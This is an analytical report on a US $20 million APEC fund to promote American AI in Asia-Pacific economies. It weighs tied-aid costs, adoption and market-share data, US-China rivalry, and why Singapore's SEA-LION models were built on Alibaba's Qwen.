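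Partner governments that hear American officials both praise cooperation and warn against Chinese models may doubt both messages. The picture of Trump beside Xi and Putin may have added to those doubts. In ABC News' *Xi projects China's global influence after hosting Trump and Putin at APEC* (2026), Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations called the image "unsettling" for American allies because it suggested that Washington would put the other great powers ahead of its partners. Governments that buy American AI partly because they trust the United States have reason to care about this.

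China and the United States each ask for more openness in the region than they give each other. China calls for open and nondiscriminatory cooperation, but it requires AI services at home to follow the Communist Party's line and keeps foreign competitors at a disadvantage.

### Talks between the two governments

The US and Chinese governments also discuss AI directly. Trump and Xi met in China in May 2026, but the competition for customers in Asia evidently continued, as Mace was promoting American AI on CNBC soon afterwards.

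Talks on AI between the United States and China seem to be more about safety than sales. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The governments have a diplomatic channel for AI, but Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a former American trade negotiator, told the Associated Press that it was unclear whether the channel's officials had met during the summit. She still considered AI "the one area where some progress has been made", because China had affirmed its concern about safety and welcomed work with the United States.

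In the US government's view, progress of that kind would not remove the need for the $20 million fund. The two governments could agree to keep AI from criminals, for example, and still offer rival systems to the same ministry in Jakarta.

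## What $20 million can change in partner economies

Divided equally among the 20 partner economies, the fund would provide $1 million to each. Without China, which is very unlikely to receive any of it, each share would be about $1.05 million. Washington could also make fewer, larger awards, such as funding five projects at $4 million each, the size of the Fueling AI grant.

Not all of the $20 million would reach the partner economies. If an American contractor adds 15 percent to the cost of the work for overhead, a $1 million award leaves about $870,000 for the work.

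### The fund beside other AI spending

Building a data center costs very roughly $10 million per megawatt of capacity, excluding chips. The whole fund would pay for about two megawatts, while large AI sites use a hundred or more. Private investors are already spending on that larger scale. *South-east Asia uniquely positioned to capitalise on AI boom* (Low, 2026) quotes Serena Yang of the financial firm CGI as saying that Southeast Asia had attracted more than $55 billion in committed AI infrastructure investment in a year.

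National programs are closer in size to the US fund, but still larger. Singapore's program to build its own language models has a budget of S$70 million (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). Even Guangzhou, where Mace promoted the US fund, has a far bigger AI fund. Yicai's *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* reports that the city and its districts will provide at most 40 percent of the money and hope to raise the rest from private investors.

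The fund could supply Microsoft's Copilot office assistant to one government with 50,000 office staff for about 13 months. Microsoft launched Copilot for large organizations at $30 per user per month, which comes to $18 million a year for that many staff. Some government contracts are much larger. In 2025, the US Defense Department gave four American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

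| Item | Approximate cost | Multiple of the $20 million fund |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot for 50,000 officials, one year | $18 million | 0.9 |
| Singapore's language-model program | US$54 million | 2.7 |
| One US Defense Department AI contract, at its ceiling | $200 million | 10 |
| A 100-megawatt data center, without chips | $1 billion | 50 |
| Guangzhou's AI fund | $2.9 billion | 145 |
| A year of AI infrastructure commitments in Southeast Asia | $55 billion | 2,750 |

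### What a partner economy could get for $1 million

The fund is large enough for work that consists mostly of people's time:

- **Training.** The Y-AI workshop in Southeast Asia costs about $3,100 per participant. At that rate, $1 million would train about 320 officials.
- **Procurement advice.** Two or three specialists could spend a year helping a ministry write a tender, compare offers and negotiate a contract. On a large purchase, they might save the ministry more than they cost.
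- **Rule-writing.** The American cloud project in APEC, with three workshops and a report, costs about $301,000. A partner government could have three projects of that size.
- **A pilot.** A hospital or ministry could test one system for a year.

A pilot in Thai hospitals might spend the $870,000 on engineers and a project manager ($450,000), software licenses for 500 doctors ($180,000), preparing the records ($140,000) and independent testing ($100,000). These figures are invented to illustrate how quickly a modest trial uses up the money. The ministry would have to take over the running costs in the second year.

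The fund could help a government decide whether to buy data centers, nationwide systems or long-term subscriptions, and from whom. It is too small to pay for them or to train a leading AI model.

### How a small grant could lead to a large purchase

If the fund pays for 20 pilots and only one leads to the 50,000-user contract described above, American sales from that contract would exceed the cost of the whole fund in a little over a year. But the fund deserves credit only if the government would otherwise have bought a rival's product or nothing. A grant might make that difference in four ways, each of which depends on conditions that a funding agency can't fully control.

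Shaping standards costs least when it is done early. If an adviser helps a health ministry choose its security requirements and data formats, companies that already meet them have an advantage in every later tender. This works only if the adviser arrives before the ministry has settled its rules and the ministry then enforces them. The rules also have to give American products an advantage over Chinese ones. Neutral standards may not do that, since the big Chinese cloud companies hold many of the same international security certificates as their American competitors.

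A regional standard would reach more buyers. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that Singapore plans to align AI governance across Southeast Asia when it chairs ASEAN, the region's association of governments. But Singapore has plenty of experts, so American advisers would probably have more influence in a government with fewer experts.

Trained staff can also affect a purchase, because people tend to recommend what they know. This happens only if the trainees stay in government, have some say over what it buys, and have skills specific to one supplier. An engineer who learns to run Amazon's cloud would need retraining to run Alibaba's, but an official who learns to write good prompts can use that skill with almost any chatbot.

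A pilot can give the supplier a reference customer to show other ministries if the results are good, the ministry is willing to publish them, and other buyers see the case as similar to their own. Another reference customer would help least in Singapore, where American companies already have well-known customers. Xinhua's *Singapore-based Sea Ltd. expands AI partnership with OpenAI across Southeast Asia, Brazil* (2026) describes one, the owner of the shopping platform Shopee. A hospital that uses American AI in Tok Pisin, one of Papua New Guinea's national languages, would be more valuable because few such examples exist.

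The last route is the cost of switching. Once a ministry has moved its records to one company's cloud and connected its other software to them, leaving is slow and expensive. Models are much easier to replace, especially open-weight ones. A grant that pays for a year's access to a chatbot therefore gives a ministry little reason to stay with the supplier. A grant that pays to move the ministry's data could affect its purchases for a decade, which is better for American sales but riskier for the ministry.

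### What tied aid costs

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has tried for decades to reduce tied aid. According to its *DAC Recommendation on Untying Official Development Assistance* (2001, last revised in 2026), tying can raise a project's costs by as much as 15 to 30 percent. If that range applied to the whole fund, its $20 million would buy only what $15.4 million to $17.4 million could buy on the open market.

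The estimate may not fit AI very well. An American software company often charges similar prices everywhere, so a tied grant doesn't necessarily raise the price of its product. The larger cost could come from ruling out a cheaper Chinese or local product that would do the same job.

A full grant covers the extra cost at first, but the partner government has to pay to renew the licenses when the grant ends. It should therefore ask for the third-year price before accepting a free first year.

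Tied aid may also slow a country's development. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites research on 152 developing countries between 1973 and 2013 that found this effect. In such studies, it is hard to separate the effect of tying from the effects of whatever led some countries to receive more tied aid, so the OECD's cost estimate is the better guide for a single project.

Donors' own companies win many aid contracts even when the aid is formally untied. The OECD found that 91.5 percent of the aid its recommendation covers was formally untied in 2020. But *Strings still attached*, a report by Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups, found that 52 percent of reported untied contract awards went to suppliers in the donor's own country. Eurodad's earlier report, *More than half of aid spent on procurement* (2018), found that the United States was among the donors with the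 highest share going to domestic suppliers, at $9 or more of every $10 reported.

### Does aid win later exports?

The US government has some reason to hope for later sales, because research has linked aid to exports from the donor country. The economist Don Wagner estimated in 2003 that each dollar of aid was associated with about $1.33 of exports from the donor to the recipient. In a 2009 study of German aid, Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso and colleagues put the long-run figure between $1.04 and $1.50. At Wagner's rate, the $20 million fund would be associated with about $27 million in exports.

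The two studies are a weak basis for a forecast because they measured aid in general rather than tied aid alone, and covered goods rather than software. Governments also tend to give aid where their companies already do business, so some of these exports would have happened without the aid.

Defenders of tying also argue that voters may support foreign aid more readily if some of the money returns home. The OECD accepts a version of this argument for technical cooperation, saying donors may care about "maintaining a basic sense of national involvement". Another argument is that China ties much of its lending to Chinese goods, so a donor that unties its aid may end up paying its competitor's companies. Security is a stronger reason for tying in AI than in most fields, because Washington would be unlikely to pay for Chinese software in a ministry whose systems it wants to protect.

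These arguments justify excluding Chinese suppliers better than they justify excluding everyone else. A grant that also allowed Japanese, South Korean or local companies to compete would serve the same security aim at a lower cost to the buyer.

### Is the fund tied aid?

The fund is probably tied aid in the ordinary sense. Its stated purpose is to support the adoption of "American AI technologies" (Reuters, *Washington unveils $20m AI fund at APEC amid China rivalry*, 2026), and a grant on those terms would be hard to spend on a Thai or French product.

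The OECD's rules apply only to official development assistance, which is aid whose main purpose is the development of poorer countries. Nine of the 20 partner economies can receive it: China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Papua New Guinea, Peru, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. A grant to Singapore or Japan would not count as development aid, whatever its conditions.

The untying recommendation would not apply even in the nine economies, because it covers only the poorest or most indebted countries, and no APEC member is in those categories. It is not binding, and it excludes free-standing technical cooperation, such as training, which is probably what much of the money will buy. The United States could therefore tie all of the money without breaking the recommendation.

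What matters for classification is the rules on spending, as OECD's *Untied aid in Development Co-operation* explains. Three versions of the fund would have different results:

| What the grant does | Is it tied? |
|---|---|
| Buys American software for a ministry | Yes |
| Pays an American contractor to train officials on American products | Yes in practice, though the untying recommendation does not cover it |
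| Pays for independent advice, after which the ministry may buy from anyone | The later purchase is untied, though the adviser may favor American products |

Cuts to US aid also affect how partner governments see the offer. US development aid fell by 56.9 percent in 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's *International aid fell sharply in 2025, says OECD*. An AI workshop may not earn goodwill from a health ministry that lost American support for its clinics.

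### Who already uses AI

Dividing the money equally would ignore large differences between partner economies. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The estimates cover every APEC member except Brunei and Hong Kong.

| Share using generative AI | APEC economies |
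|---|---|
| Over 60% | Singapore (63.4%) |
| 30–45% | New Zealand (43.0%), Australia (39.5%), Canada (37.3%), South Korea (37.1%), Taiwan (31.8%), United States (31.3%) |
| 20–30% | Vietnam (26.5%), Chile (22.7%), Japan (22.5%), Malaysia (21.8%), Mexico (20.1%), Philippines (20.1%) |
| 10–20% | Peru (16.4%), China (16.4%), Indonesia (14.1%), Thailand (12.4%) |
| Under 10% | Russia (9.5%), Papua New Guinea (7.7%) |

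The estimates come from anonymous data on Microsoft's products, which the company adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), coverage is thin in Russia and parts of China, so the Chinese figure in particular is uncertain. The estimates count anyone who used AI at all during the period, and they don't show whether governments use it.

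AI use kept rising in the second quarter of 2026. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), citing Microsoft, puts the share of working-age people using AI at 40.6 percent in South Korea, 24.7 percent in Japan and 18.8 percent worldwide. Thailand's share rose by one percentage point to 13.4 percent, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). That is an increase of about half a million working-age Thais in three months, so a program that trains 320 people at a time will not show up in these statistics.

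Better products seem to have mattered much more than diplomacy for AI adoption. Microsoft attributes recent growth in Asia partly to better performance in local languages. In South Korea, ChatGPT use surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. On Japanese professional exams, accuracy rose from about 51 percent in earlier models to more than 90 percent in recent ones. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in this explanation, but it is reasonable because few people will use an assistant that writes their language badly.

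Aid has a clearer role where people lack electricity, internet access or digital skills, which Microsoft identifies as barriers in poorer countries. Its earlier report, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), finds that countries which invested early in infrastructure, skills and government use are still ahead. Of these, the $20 million fund could mainly help with skills and government use. In Papua New Guinea, many people would still need a reliable connection first.

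### Whose models they use

American companies dominate the market for consumer chatbots. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a paper by Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) for the American research organization RAND, found that American services received about 93 percent of visits to AI websites from 135 countries in August 2025. Chinese services had grown 460 percent in two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, but from a low base.

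More recent figures show the same pattern. Kai T, citing data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had about 84 percent of the global market for AI assistants at the end of May 2026. In South Korea, ChatGPT and Gemini were the two most popular AI tools in an S&P Global survey (2026), even though Korean products were available. Among APEC economies, the main exceptions are China and Russia. DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China and about 43 percent in Russia at the end of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*.

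Software developers can use OpenRouter to send work to many different models. Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent within a few months in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. In one week of spring 2026, the six most-used models were all Chinese, according to The Manila Times' *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026). OpenRouter's rankings exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market because its customers are mostly independent developers and small startups that watch their costs.

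The two sets of figures measure different things. Website visits leave out models, often Chinese, that companies run on their own machines or build into their products. OpenRouter's data leave out almost everyone who uses ChatGPT directly.

If the $20 million fund taught officials to use an American chatbot, it would mostly support a choice they were likely to make anyway. A grant is more likely to change the decisions of universities, startups, government technology agencies and others who build services on top of a model, because the competition is much closer among them.

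### Why Singapore built on Qwen

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is the best example of such a decision. It is a family of free models from AI Singapore, the country's national AI program. The models are designed to work well with the region's languages and cultures, which models trained mainly on English often handle badly. Tan, a senior minister of state, said SEA-LION does not compete with the world's leading models.

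AI Singapore usually builds these models by taking an existing open-weight model, known as the base, and training it further on Southeast Asian text. For an earlier generation, it used American bases, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The paper *SEA-LION* describes those versions, which support 11 languages, including Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer and Tamil.

In November 2025, AI Singapore released a new flagship on a Chinese base, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Several advantages probably contributed to the choice:

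- **Languages.** Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, according to TechNode (2025). Alibaba had also trained it to translate and to handle text that mixes English with local languages, which is common in the region, as Tech Edition (2025) explains.
- **Help.** Alibaba gave technical support for the later stages of training. AI Singapore selected regional data and tested the results.
- **Size.** The finished model can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Alibaba Cloud, so a small business or school can use it without renting a server.
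- **License.** Alibaba published Qwen3 under a standard open-source license that allows commercial use. Meta's license for Llama has more conditions.

At its release, the model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore developed the test, but it had no obvious reason to favor a Chinese base over an American one. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a newer version, also built on an Alibaba model, Qwen3.6.

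SEA-LION has versions built on four open base models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. Singapore's switch from Meta to Alibaba was therefore less complete than headlines suggested. AI Singapore can compare the base models and easily move its data and methods to whichever is best.

### What American offer might have changed the choice

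A rough calculation shows which part of a rival offer a grant could have paid for. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token, or fragment of text. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so this would take about 4.8 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, the computing would cost $10 million to $14 million. Staff, data and failed attempts would add to that, so the fund could not have paid for a better base model.

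Adapting a model is far cheaper. According to TechNode, the new SEA-LION was trained on a further 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. By the same calculation, that training takes about 13,000 chip-hours and costs less than $50,000. Even if data and staff raised the total to a few million dollars, one award could cover it.

A grant could therefore have paid for everything except the most important part, a base model that was already good at the region's languages and had a simple license. Only an American AI company could have supplied that. The best offer would have combined such a model with a few of the company's engineers in Singapore, free computing, and money to collect text in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Singapore can afford the computing and the text collection itself, so the model and the engineers would have mattered most.

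*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) similarly argues that the United States needs its companies to adopt permissive licensing to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its technology. The State Department can encourage this, but a $20 million fund is too small to change a large company's business model.

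### Why buyers use both

Leslie Teo, who leads AI Singapore's product work, described the aim of the partnership with Alibaba as AI that is "open, affordable and locally relevant", according to Computer Weekly. Most of the reasons that officials and analysts in the region give for using Chinese models concern openness, affordability or local relevance, and few involve a preference for China.

Price is the simplest reason to choose a Chinese model. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at $25. If a health ministry produced a million 500-token summaries a month, the output would cost $140 with the first model and $12,500 with the second. The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a small, cheap model against an expensive flagship, and American companies sell cheaper models too. Even the more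 expensive option, at $150,000 a year, might cost a ministry less than its engineers. For a startup with millions of users, though, the difference could decide whether the product makes money.

Cheap models can succeed without being the best. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that "good enough" Chinese products may become the default in much of the world, and argued for promoting American exports on that basis. The fund fits that argument, but buyers would still compare American and Chinese prices once a one-year subsidy ended.

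Better Korean and Japanese helped American chatbots, while wider coverage of Southeast Asian languages helped China's Qwen. Local companies are also filling gaps in language coverage. In October 2026 the Indonesian technology group GoTo released a free model for Indonesian and four regional languages, which businesses may use commercially (Yeo, 2026, *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*). GoTo still depends on a foreign company for much of its computing, because it had already moved half of its infrastructure to Alibaba Cloud.

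Sovereignty partly means avoiding that kind of dependence, on China or on the United States. Lee, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says Southeast Asian governments are determined not to make strategic decisions they can't reverse. They fear choosing the losing side and expect to gain more by staying open to both. Lee adds that, contrary to American assumptions, they don't necessarily see China as the region's main threat.

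Western critics worry about censorship and security flaws in Chinese AI, but The Wire China finds fewer such concerns in Southeast Asia, where some people argue that American AI is just as bad. A government with that view will not pay much more for an American product on security grounds alone, but it may still prefer one because it works better or because its staff already use it.

Officials also have diplomatic reasons to avoid the question. At the APEC ministers' meeting in Chengdu, Thailand's digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, said the emphasis should be on moving forward together, not on which economy was moving faster. Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026) reported the remark. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and had reason to choose it, but the remark is consistent with Lee's account.

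A ministry that uses both suppliers needs staff who understand each cloud, may lose bulk discounts, and has to keep sensitive data out of whichever system it trusts less. For a large government, the bargaining power is probably worth the extra work and any lost discounts, but a small one may have to choose a main supplier and keep its data in a form that it can move.

Some products already combine American and Chinese technology and money. Xinhua's report from Chengdu describes AI Class ASEAN, a learning platform that the Jakarta-based ASEAN Foundation runs with support from Google's charitable arm. Its chatbot uses SEA-LION, a family of models whose flagship is built on China's Qwen, though the report does not specify which version the chatbot uses.
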